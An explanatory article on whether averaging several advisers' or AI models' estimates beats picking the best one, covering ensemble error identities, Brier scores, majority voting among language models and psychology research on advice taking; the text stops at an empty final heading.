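# Picking the best AI model or averaging several: which gives better decisions

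## Picking one adviser or averaging several: the basic arithmetic

Combining advice means turning several estimates of the same thing into one estimate to act on. The advisers may be people or AI models, and their estimates may be numbers, probabilities, choices from a list or written answers. Someone with several advisers can pick one and ignore the rest, or average all the estimates with equal weights. Statisticians, economists and psychologists have studied this choice for more than a century, mostly with human forecasters and statistical models. People now also face it when they ask several AI models the same question and get different answers.

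Suppose a manager asks two AI models how many units a shop will sell next month. One forecasts 90, the other 120, and the shop sells 100. The forecasts err by 10 and 20, but their mean, 105, errs by only 5, so averaging beats following either model. If the models had instead forecast 110 and 130, their errors would have been 10 and 30, and the mean, 120, would have erred by 20, the average of the two errors. In that case, the manager's expected error would be the same whether she averaged the forecasts or picked one by coin toss.

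The two cases differ in whether the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth. A forecast of 90 is too low and one of 120 is too high, so part of one error cancels part of the other. Forecasts of 110 and 130 are both too high, so their errors don't cancel. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) call it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. They point out that if two judges bracket the truth at least once, averaging must beat the average judge, though many people in their experiments believed otherwise.

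### What averaging guarantees

For any number of advisers, the error of their averaged forecast is never larger than their average error, whether error is absolute or squared. For example, if the true value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 120 have errors of −10 and +20. The error of their mean is the mean of these errors, +5, while their average absolute error is 15. Errors with opposite signs at least partly cancel and errors with the same sign don't, so the absolute error of the mean can't exceed the average absolute error.

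Squared error weights large misses disproportionately, so the mean of two different forecasts has a lower squared error than the forecasts do on average, even when both miss in the same direction. If the true value is 100, forecasts of 110 and 130 have squared errors of 100 and 900, which average 500. Their mean, 120, has a squared error of 400.

The mean forecast is guaranteed only to err no more than the advisers do on average, so the best adviser may still beat it. Suppose two advisers make errors of *a* and *b*, where *a* is the smaller. If both forecasts fall on the same side of the truth, the mean errs by (*a* + *b*)/2, which is never less than *a*. If they fall on opposite sides, the mean errs by (*b* − *a*)/2, which is less than *a* only when *b* is less than three times *a*. When actual sales are 100, forecasts of 90 and 120 meet that condition. Forecasts of 98 and 120 don't, because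 their mean of 109 errs by 9 while the better model errs by 2. The manager learns which model was better on this question only once the sales are in, and beforehand has at most a track record to go on.

### The Krogh-Vedelsby identity

In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for the gain. They were working on groups of neural networks, but the algebra applies to any advisers. The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the members minus their spread, where the spread is the mean squared distance of the members from their own average. With forecasts *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, average *m* and truth *y*:

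(*m* − *y*)² = mean of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − mean of (*f*ᵢ − *m*)²

The proof takes one step. Each adviser's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth. Square that sum and take the mean over advisers, and the cross term disappears, because distances from an average sum to zero. The manager's numbers check out, with a truth of 100 in each row:

| Forecasts | Their mean | Mean squared error of members | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
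|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 120 | 105 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 110 and 130 | 120 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 98 and 120 | 109 | 202 | 121 | 81 |

The manager can calculate the spread before any sales come in, because it depends only on the forecasts. Forecasts of 90 and 120 have a spread of 225. Since the squared error on the left can't be negative, the members' mean squared error must be at least 225, and at least one of the two forecasts must be off by 15 or more. A large spread therefore proves that at least one forecast is far off. But a small spread doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because, as Krogh and Vedelsby warn, advisers can agree closely and all be far from the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby also note that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

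The identity also works with unequal weights, as long as they are not negative and sum to one, so it is useful to a manager who has some idea which model is better. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its members has no more expected squared error than one member drawn at random, where the draw may favour the more skilled. A simple average always passes this test if every member is equally likely to be drawn, but it can fail if the draw favours the more skilled. By the identity, a weighted average always passes if its weights are the probabilities of the draw. A manager inclined to follow model A seven times in ten and model B three times in ten can instead give A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3 every time, and expect no more squared error. The argument doesn't help a manager who can pick the best adviser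 with certainty, because all the weight then goes to that adviser.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) caution in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite the identity to explain why every ensemble (a group of models with one pooled output) works. The form above holds only for squared error and the arithmetic mean.

### From Galton's ox to forecast combination

The best-known early case comes from a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported a median of 1207 lb for the 787 usable estimates and a true weight of 1198 lb. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct these figures to 1208 lb and 1197 lb. The mean estimate was also 1197 lb. Because the mean had no error, the identity makes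 the typical (root-mean-square) error of a competitor equal to the standard deviation of the estimates, about 62 lb. One competitor also guessed 1197 lb, but Galton could not have identified that person beforehand. This was a single ox, and the mean's exact match was partly luck.

The idea is older than Galton. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) traces it to Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same quantity. The modern literature dates from *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which merged two sets of airline passenger forecasts using each set's past errors. The merged forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either original set, a stronger result than the guarantee of doing at least as well as the average adviser. Clemen's review found near-unanimous evidence that combining improves accuracy, and that simple averages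 often do about as well as elaborate schemes. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reached much the same view after fifty years of work. It adds that component forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping data. AI models raise the same concern because their errors are often correlated.

### Probability forecasts

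Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the shop will sell more than 100 units. A probability forecast for such a question is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for a 70% chance of "yes".

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Brier (1950) proposed the measure for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. His version also adds the squared gap for "no rain", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are exactly twice today's. In his example,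 rain fell on three occasions out of ten. On today's scale, the ten forecasts scored 0.095, while forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21.

The Brier score is a squared error, so the Krogh-Vedelsby identity applies to it directly. But two forecasts can never bracket the outcome, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and no forecast can fall outside that range. On any single yes-or-no question, therefore, one of the advisers does at least as well as the average. Over a series of questions, the average can still beat both advisers. Suppose two events both happen, and one adviser gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 while another gave them 0.5 and 0.9. Each adviser has a Brier score of 0.13. The average forecast is 0.7 for both events, which gives a better score of 0.09, even though one of the advisers beat the average on each event.

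Calibration is a separate property. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid describes a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier's paper gives an example of poor calibration from a series of 85 forecasts, in which rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

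The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has about 1.39 and 20% about −1.39. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. If the starting probability is 50% and each of two independent clues would alone raise it to 80%, together they give log-odds of about 2.77, or a probability of about 94%.

One can also average forecasts on the log-odds scale. Wood and colleagues work through the forecasts 0.7 and 0.97, whose log-odds are about 0.85 and 3.48. The mean of these is 2.16, which converts back to a probability of about 0.896, compared with a plain mean of 0.835. The log-odds scale stretches distances near 0 and 1, so the more confident forecast has more influence on the average. Which average to prefer depends partly on the measure of error. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm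 of the probability given to what happened, Wood and colleagues show that averaging log-odds obeys an identity of the Krogh-Vedelsby form. The plain mean of the probabilities still never does worse than the average member on that score, but the size of its gain depends on the outcome, so nobody can compute it in advance.

### When answers are categories or text

Answers such as "approve" and "reject", or four candidate diagnoses, can't be averaged, so the usual counterpart is a majority vote, which takes the answer that most advisers give, or the most common answer when there are more than two options. Its classic justification is the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies to committees of language models. If each model is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the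 accuracy of the vote approaches 100% as the committee grows. With three independent models that are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right 78.4% of the time, and with five it is right 83.7% of the time. The effect reverses when each model is right less than half the time, so three models with 40% accuracy produce a vote with only 35.2% accuracy.

Without independence, a vote lacks even the guarantee that an average has. Suppose three models answer five yes-or-no questions. All three get the first two right, and on each of the other three a different model is right alone. Each model scores 60%, but the majority vote scores 40%. A two-to-one split helps the vote when the pair is right and hurts it when the dissenter is right, and the split looks the same in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that when answers can only be right or wrong, no method of combining them has a gain that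 can be computed from their disagreement without knowing the correct answers.

Voting also ignores how sure each adviser is. If three advisers put the chance of "yes" at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority vote is "no", but the average probability is about 0.57, which favours "yes".

Measurements on language models have given mixed results. In *From Small to Large* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, a majority vote of twelve models got 88.0% right and the best single model got 88.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Asking all twelve cost about ten times as much. Even the best committee of any size, chosen with hindsight, got only 89.4%.

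Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, got a much larger gain on multiple-choice competition mathematics problems. They tested eight models with five differently worded prompts each. The best combination of model and prompt was right 50.4% of the time, and a vote over all the combinations was right 62.7% of the time. Most of the voters were wrong more often than right, which would make a vote unreliable on yes-or-no questions. With more than two options, the right answer can still get the most votes because the wrong votes are split among the others.

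For free text, such as a report or a plan, people often replace the vote with a written synthesis, in which another model, the summarizer, reads all the responses and composes one answer. The summarizer can weigh the reasoning behind each response as well as count conclusions, but it can also make errors that a vote count can't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good synthesis beats voting on the multiple-choice tests, though voting was competitive on a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy also depended heavily on which model was the summarizer. On the mathematics problems, the model Aya Expanse reached 65.8% when working from the whole pool's responses, slightly above the vote. Another model, AceReason-Nemotron, reached 31.3% in the same role, which was half the vote's accuracy and lower than its own accuracy when answering alone.

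### Several models, or one model several times

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Pooling repeated answers from one model is therefore an alternative to pooling answers from several models. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) calls the first a self-ensemble and the second a heterogeneous ensemble.

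Averaging repeated answers from one model uses the same arithmetic as averaging different advisers, but the repeated answers can share an error. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 118, 120 and 122 on three attempts, when the truth is 100. Averaging removes the variation between attempts but leaves the shared error of 20. Wood and colleagues state this as a theorem, which separates a model's bias, the error that remains after averaging over all the randomness in how the model was produced, from its variance, the error due to that randomness. Pooling models from one family reduces only the variance. Pooling sufficiently different families also brings the bias below the members' average. Rewording the question helps only partly at best, because Zhang and colleagues found that different prompts to one model usually produce more similar responses than one prompt to different models.

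People show a similar pattern. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reviews experiments in which averaging two guesses from the same person was more accurate than using a single guess, but the improvement was smaller than from averaging the guesses of different people.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested the choice on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They drew three forecasts per question from each of five models and scored every possible team of five forecasts. The best team had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score more than leaving out any other member, because its forecasts resembled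 the others' least. The drop was about 1.7 points on a scale where constant answers of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

The experiment supports mixing models less firmly than Aitchison and colleagues suggest. Each model made only three forecasts, so the experiment could not compare mixed teams of five with teams of five from a single model. They also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates its score. Still, the best team used at most two forecasts from any one model, even though it could have used three from the strongest.

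## Evidence that people pick one adviser instead of averaging

Psychologists have studied whether people know that averaging usually beats following a randomly chosen adviser, and whether they act on it. In some experiments, participants make their own estimate and may revise it after seeing someone else's. In others, they only decide how to use several advisers' forecasts. In both settings, people often pick one estimate, though they average more readily when none of the estimates is their own.

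### What people expect an average to achieve

Larrick and Soll studied the misconception that the average of two estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. The more often the judges bracket the truth, with one estimate too high and the other too low, the more wrong this belief is. Suppose one judge always errs by 10 and another always errs by 20, so the average judge errs by 15. The average of their estimates also errs by 15 if they never bracket the truth, but it errs by 10 on average if they bracket it on half the questions, and by 5 if they bracket it every time.

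Larrick and Soll tested for this misconception in three experiments. Participants reasoned from summary data in the first, from specific instances in the second, and about averaging as a concept in the third. The misconception was common in all three, but less so when participants observed or assumed a higher bracketing rate. In the second experiment, it also became less common when Larrick and Soll made the bracketing easier to see. Many people can evidently work out the benefit of averaging once they notice errors on opposite sides of the truth, but they don't look for such errors unprompted.

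A fourth experiment found that participants held the misconception because they relied on flawed rules of inference and were poor at extensional reasoning, which here means checking what the average would do in each individual case. One tempting rule is to average the sizes of the judges' errors and ignore their direction, so that errors of 10 and 20 always become 15.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick found the same belief in a survey of 96 adults, reported in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a 2012 working draft marked "Please do not cite without permission". The draft's figures are provisional, since the three researchers published the finished paper as *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). The survey described a committee of five people who forecast attendance at a film series. The best forecaster missed by 10 people per film on average, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. Asked how far the average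 of all five forecasts would miss, 67 of the 96 answered 30, the mean of the five errors. Asked about the average of the two best forecasters, 59 answered 15.

The average could miss by at most 30, and only if all five forecasts fell on the same side of the truth for every film. If the errors were unrelated, centred on zero and bell-shaped, the average would miss by about 15. But the best forecaster misses by only 10, so a theatre manager who trusted the records could understand averaging and still follow that one person. The 67 respondents were probably wrong about the average, but the survey doesn't show that they would have chosen badly.

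### Revising one's own estimate

Most research on advice has used a simple procedure. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate of the same quantity, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure the effect of the advice by dividing the change in the participant's estimate by the gap between the advice and the first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

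Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) illustrate the measure with someone who first estimates 150, hears 163 from an adviser and settles on 155. That person moved 5 of the 13 units between the two estimates, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 1 means adopting it, and 0.5 means averaging the two estimates.

Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual mean weight on advice at between 0.2 and 0.3, so people give their own estimate 70% to 80% of the weight. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Participants can't all be better informed than one another, so better knowledge can't justify the discounting for everyone. When the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on advice is 0.5.

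Adding more advisers doesn't remove the tendency. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, showed participants two, four or eight other opinions after they had made their own estimates. The participants heavily discounted opinions that were far from their own. Their accuracy still improved substantially, but less than it could have. A statistician might also discount an outlying opinion, but would measure its distance from the middle of the whole group rather than from one person's estimate. A participant whose first estimate was far off would therefore tend to discount the opinions that could have corrected it.

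People judge the accuracy of groups more sensibly than they use group advice. *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009) reports four studies in which participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones and relied more on advice from a group than on advice from an individual. But group size only modestly affected how far they revised their estimates, and most of them gave their first estimates too much weight. If someone hears from eight equally good advisers, equal weighting would give their own estimate one ninth of the weight.

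### How pooled weights hide picking

If people give advice a mean weight of 0.25 over many questions, that average can come from two different habits. One person might move a quarter of the way towards the adviser's estimate on every question. Another might keep her own estimate on three questions out of four and switch to the adviser's on the fourth.

Moving partway toward the adviser's answer every time and switching to it completely some of the time differ in accuracy. Suppose the person and the adviser each have a mean squared error of 100, and their errors are unrelated and average zero. Averaging the two answers on every question would halve the mean squared error to 50. Moving a quarter of the way toward the adviser's answer each time would reduce it to 62.5, which is three quarters of the reduction from averaging. Switching to the adviser's answer on every fourth question would leave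 it at 100, because each final answer would still be a single estimate and no errors would cancel.

Regression has the same problem because it fits one set of weights to all of a participant's answers. Mannes and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Fischer and Harvey (1999), in which participants combined four people's forecasts without any feedback about who was more accurate. The fitted weights were equal, which could mean either that participants averaged the forecasts or that they followed each forecaster exclusively on a quarter of the trials.

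To tell the two habits apart, researchers have to look at each trial separately. Soll and Larrick (2009) did so for people revising their own estimates, and Mannes and colleagues quote one of their studies as representative:

| What the participant did | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Kept their own estimate | 36.1% |
| Adopted the adviser's estimate | 10.0% |
| Moved 40–60% of the way to the advice | 17.5% |
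| Anything else | 36.4% |

Participants therefore chose one estimate outright on 46.1% of trials, more than two and a half times as often as they roughly averaged. Many of the remaining answers must have been unequal compromises, which can also cancel some error, so picking was common but far from universal. Himmelstein and Budescu make the same distinction in a statistical model, where a person first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, each with some probability. Only a person who compromises then gives the advice a weight between 0 and 1. Two people with the same mean weight can therefore differ considerably in how often they decline, adopt or compromise.

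### Choosing among eleven economists

People revising their own estimates may hold on to them out of pride, or because they know things the adviser doesn't. Mannes and colleagues removed both reasons in an experiment by having 80 students rely entirely on other people's forecasts. The students predicted the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills six months ahead, using real forecasts from eleven economists who had taken part in all 24 of the *Wall Street Journal*'s half-yearly surveys between January 1994 and July 2005.

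The experiment ran for 24 rounds, one per survey. After each round, the students saw the actual rate, every economist's forecast and error, and the same figures for the average of all eleven. They then chose whom to rely on in the next round, without seeing the new forecasts. Each student received $5 plus an accuracy bonus that averaged $3.53. Half of the students could choose either a single economist or the average of all eleven. The other half could also choose any subset, and their forecast was then the average of that subset.

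| Options | Chose one economist | Chose a subset | Chose all eleven | Mean error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or all eleven | 80.0% | not available | 20.0% | 0.52 |
| One, any subset or all eleven | 13.0% | 59.4% | 27.6% | 0.50 |

Averaging all eleven economists in every round would have produced a mean error of 0.48. Only three of the economists beat that over the whole period, and 16 of the 80 students in the two groups had a mean error below 0.48. In the group without subsets, the typical student chose the average in only two of the 24 rounds, and four of the 40 students chose it more than half the time.

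In the first round, when the students knew nothing about the economists' records, 66 of the 80 chose the average of all eleven. Once they could see who had done well, the number fell to between 4 and 24 per round, with a median of 17. Some students saw each economist's average error over all earlier rounds as well as the latest error, but this didn't lead them to return to the average. Among those who could choose subsets, it made students more likely to pick a single economist instead of a subset.

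The 80% figure depends heavily on the options available. When students could choose subsets, they picked a single economist only 13% of the time. The most popular subset was a pair, at 28.7% of choices. Most students wanted to leave out economists with poor records, but they tended to leave out too many. Always choosing the two best performers from the previous round would have given an error of 0.51, slightly worse than averaging everyone, while choosing the best three would have given 0.47.

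The experiment is better evidence of how people choose than of how much accuracy they lose by choosing that way. The students in the first group had about 8% more error than if they had always averaged, which isn't a large difference. All 80 participants also saw the same eleven economists and the same 24 interest rates, so a few unusual periods could have changed the comparison for everyone. Mannes and colleagues have broader evidence on accuracy from about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. For each of six economic indicators, the panel's average was more accurate than the economist with the best cumulative record.

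Two further studies in the draft suggest a similar preference. In one, 40 students rated the accuracy of several strategies for using about 50 economists' forecasts, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 7 ("extremely accurate"). Averaging the whole panel scored 4.28, about the same as following whoever had been most accurate in the previous period (4.40). Following the economist with the best long-run record scored 5.22, as did averaging the five best from the previous period. Another 24 students ranked the same strategies, and only two put averaging the whole panel first.

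In the other study, 201 adults chose which members of a five-person film committee to take forecasts from. Over the last 30 films, the members' forecasts had missed by an average of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 people. Respondents who chose several members would get the average of those members' forecasts. Of the 201 respondents, 44 chose one member, 82 chose two, 59 chose three, 5 chose four and 11 chose all five.

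The scenario didn't say how correlated the advisers' errors were, so it is hard to say how many of these 201 people chose badly. If the errors were unrelated and followed a bell curve centred on zero, the average of all five advisers would miss by about 14 people, less than the average of any smaller group. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average of all five would miss by about 20, no better than the best adviser alone, and the average of the best two would miss by about 18. The popular choice of two advisers could therefore have been a good one. Preferring a few advisers counts as chasing the expert only if averaging more of them would have been more accurate.

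### Why people pick

One proposed cause is the mistaken theory of averaging that Larrick and Soll identified. People who believe that an average performs only as well as the average adviser will see including weaker advisers as a pure loss. Mannes and colleagues call this the belief that averaging "locks in mediocrity". The students' choices fit this belief, since the economists looked interchangeable in the first round and unequal afterwards.

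The film-committee study tested the explanation more directly by asking respondents 15 questions about averaging and the committee members. People who thought averaging was more accurate were more likely to average all five members than to rely on the best one. Choosing a subset over a single member was more closely related to doubts about whether past performance predicts future performance. Mannes and colleagues conclude that people who choose two or three advisers are mostly hedging against having misidentified the best one, rather than trying to make errors cancel. However, all the beliefs together explained little of the variation in people's choices, and the beliefs about averaging and past performance each fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in their overall tests.

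Experience may not correct the theory. Larrick and Soll suggest that people have few opportunities to learn the benefits of averaging, and the economists' results show why learning might be hard even with full feedback. In a panel of eleven, at least one forecaster will nearly always be closer to the truth than the average. A student looking at the latest results would therefore usually see that someone had beaten the average, though often a different person from the time before. To see the advantage of averaging, a student has to compare it with a consistent policy of picking over many rounds.

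A second possible cause is that people overestimate their ability to spot experts. In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the economist Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate member of its panel of about 50 over the previous six months. Mannes and colleagues found that his forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. One forecaster is weak evidence, but earlier research on groups also gives reason to doubt that people can spot experts. Some of the studies that Mannes and colleagues review found a modest positive link between group members' perceived and actual expertise, while others found no link or a negative one. They take this to mean that people can reliably identify the better members of a group but not the best.

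When people lack a good record of advisers' past performance, they fall back on other signs of expertise. Mannes and colleagues list confidence, talkativeness and the amount of information an adviser has, none of which reliably indicates accuracy. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) found that decision makers were more confident when their advisers agreed and said they were confident, and when the event seemed predictable. Participants largely ignored whether the advisers relied on the same underlying information, which is harder to see than these other cues.

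The last cause applies only when one of the estimates is a person's own. Psychologists have offered two main explanations for egocentric discounting. One is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. The other is that people believe they are better judges than others. Soll and Mannes (2011) compared the two explanations in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* and found neither adequate.

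A general reluctance to change one's mind doesn't explain it well either. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018) points out that when people revise probabilities after getting new information, they sometimes give their prior beliefs too much weight and sometimes too little. When they consider other people's opinions, they consistently favour their own view.

### When people average

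The experiment by Soll and Mannes is also the best evidence that people don't always pick one estimate over averaging. Some participants revised their own estimate after receiving another person's, and others combined two other people's estimates. Both groups received identical feedback about how accurate the judges had been. Those revising their own estimate often ignored the advice, while those combining others' estimates tended to average. Because the feedback was the same, the difference must come from whether one of the estimates was the participant's own.

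Soll and Mannes looked at individual trials, so this result avoids the problem with pooled weights. According to Mannes and colleagues, simple averaging was common in the experiment when the judges were equally good, but people averaged less and chose more when one judge was better. Soll and Mannes add that choosing a single judge can work well in certain predictable situations, so some of that shift may have been sensible. Yaniv et al. (2012) similarly distinguish people who already hold an opinion from those who don't. They propose that people with an opinion go through a different process, in which that opinion biases the weight they give to everyone else's.

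Research on probability forecasts has found even more averaging. In *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, Budescu and Yu (2006) had participants make many decisions using forecasts from two or three advisers, who could see several clues to the answer. They compared averaging with a simple form of Bayes' rule that treats the advisers as independent sources of evidence. Under that rule, two forecasts that lean the same way produce an answer more extreme than either, which averaging cannot do. Strueder and Windschitl review this and later work in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (2024) and conclude that people have a strong tendency to average others' forecasts when judging how likely something is.

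Strueder and Windschitl suggest that people average numerical forecasts more readily than verbal ones, such as "rather likely" and "rather likely", because averaging is one of the few things most adults know how to do with two numbers. They cite experiments by Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in which people mostly averaged two numerical probabilities, but when two advisers both called an event "likely", people often concluded that it was more likely than either adviser had said.

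Their own two studies tested whether people also notice when advisers have separate evidence. Participants judged the chances of a tennis doubles team whose two players had been paired at random. They heard forecasts from two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one. If each scout has seen a different player and both are optimistic, the team's chances should be better than either forecast suggests. Participants gave more extreme estimates when the scouts had separate evidence, whether the forecasts were numerical or verbal. People can evidently take account of shared information when it is obvious, which it wasn't in the experiments by Budescu and Yu.

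However, the first of the two studies, with 241 participants, provides little evidence of whether people pick, because the two scouts always gave identical forecasts. If both say 70%, following one gives the same answer as averaging them. The forecasts in the second study differed slightly, but picking and averaging would still have led to similar answers. The choice matters most when advisers' forecasts are far apart, as the economists' sometimes are.

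Some people average even when their own judgment is involved. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) reports an experiment in which many participants settled into a fairly stable weighted average of their own judgment and a recommendation. The article contrasts this with Soll and Larrick's finding that people switch between averaging and choosing, and offers two possible explanations. Its participants repeatedly made essentially the same judgment about a proportion of colour, whereas most advice experiments use a different kind of question each time. Soll and Larrick also gave their participants no feedback after individual questions, which may have left them unsure which strategy was working.

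Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the economists experiment received it after every round and still picked a single forecaster 80% of the time when they couldn't choose a subset. But their feedback was a table of errors with eleven rows for named people and only one for the average, and it gave them a new candidate to follow each time.

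## When picking the best adviser is the right choice

Picking the best adviser is sometimes more accurate than averaging. Mannes and colleagues give the example of someone who goes into cardiac arrest in a restaurant. The other diners should ask whether there is a doctor in the room rather than take a poll on what to do, because one person may know far more than the rest and they can find that person by asking. The gap in knowledge between two economists or two AI models is rarely as large or as easy to spot.

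### The PAR model

In Soll and Larrick's PAR model (2009), the choice between picking and averaging depends on three parameters: the probability of identifying the better adviser (P), the gap in ability between the two (A), and their redundancy (R), or how much information their judgments share. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) summarise the model's results in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. Averaging is more accurate in most situations, but picking is more accurate when the gap in ability is large and easy to detect. Picking's advantage grows when the advisers share a bias, because averaging can't remove it.

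The trade-off is easy to calculate with squared errors. Suppose the better adviser's typical (root-mean-square) error is *a*, the other's is *b*, and their error correlation is *r*, which here stands in for redundancy. The expected squared errors are:

averaging: (*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*) / 4

picking: P × *a*² + (1 − P) × *b*²

A manager has two models that forecast monthly sales. Model A typically misses by 10 units and model B by 15. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two forecasts gives a mean squared error of about 81, while using A alone gives 100. Averaging is therefore more accurate even if she knows for certain that A is the better model.

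Now suppose the two models were trained on much the same data and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The mean squared error of the average rises to 141. If the manager has an 80% chance of identifying model A as the better one, picking gives an expected squared error of 125, so she should pick one model rather than average the two.

| Typical errors | Error correlation | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the better model | Picking wins if P is above |
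|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 15 | 0 | 81 | 100 | never |
| 10 and 15 | 0.8 | 141 | 100 | 67% |
| 10 and 30 | 0 | 250 | 100 | 81% |
| 10 and 30 | 0.8 | 370 | 100 | 66% |

When errors are unrelated, P has to be above 75% however much the advisers differ in accuracy, because following a very bad adviser even occasionally adds so much error. Soll and Larrick used absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses. If errors follow a bell curve, using that measure lowers the threshold in the third row from 81% to 71%.

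In some tasks P is close to 100%. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that combining judgments is almost always better than selecting one member of a group, except when the group can identify its best member with certainty. When anyone can check an answer, as with a proof or a program with a complete set of tests, a decision maker can pick the answer that passes without knowing the adviser's record.

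### Giving the better adviser more weight

Bednarik and Schultze object that the PAR model compares only two strategies. Someone who thinks model A is better can give it more weight without ignoring model B. If the two models' errors are unrelated and average zero, the best weights are inversely proportional to their mean squared errors. With typical errors of 10 and 15, model A should get 69% of the weight and model B 31%. The mean squared error is then 69, compared with 81 for equal weights and 100 for model A alone.

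The manager would have to estimate those weights, but she has plenty of room for error. Any weight on model A between 50% and 88% beats equal weights, and any weight between 39% and 99% beats following model A alone. If she mixed up the models and gave model A only 31%, her mean squared error would be 117, which is worse than with equal weights but much better than the 225 from picking model B.

Bednarik and Schultze find that picking the best adviser beats imperfect weighting when one adviser is far better and the decision maker notices this but greatly underestimates the gap. This case is narrower than the one where averaging beats imperfect weighting, which is when the advisers are similar in ability and the decision maker misjudges the difference.

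They also conclude that nobody should completely ignore an adviser, but this depends on their assumption that errors are unrelated. Once the error correlation exceeds *a*/*b*, giving any weight to model B, the weaker adviser, makes the result worse because it mostly repeats model A's errors and adds more of its own. For typical errors of 10 and 15, this threshold is 0.67. Highly correlated errors could therefore justify picking one AI model even when the gap in accuracy is modest, as long as the user knows which model is better.

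Forecasting data show that a clearly weaker adviser can still be useful. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) had four language models answer 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. The models did not see that forecast. After calibration, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecast's, so anyone picking the more accurate source would have ignored the models. Yet combining both sources, with weights fitted to earlier questions, improved on the existing forecast by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

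Tiwari and colleagues derive when such a gain is possible. Let *d* be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and *e* the existing forecast minus the outcome. The best weight on the model and the resulting reduction in the Brier score are:

weight = −mean(*de*) / mean(*d*²)

reduction = mean(*de*)² / mean(*d*²)

A model should therefore get a positive weight if its forecasts tend to differ from the existing one in the direction of the truth. Neither the size of the difference nor the model's accuracy is enough on its own to determine this. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, the potential gain fell by about half.

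The improvement was small in absolute terms, from a Brier score of about 0.076 to about 0.073. Picking the existing forecast would have been nearly as accurate and would have saved the work of collecting past outcomes and fitting weights.

### Why past winners disappoint

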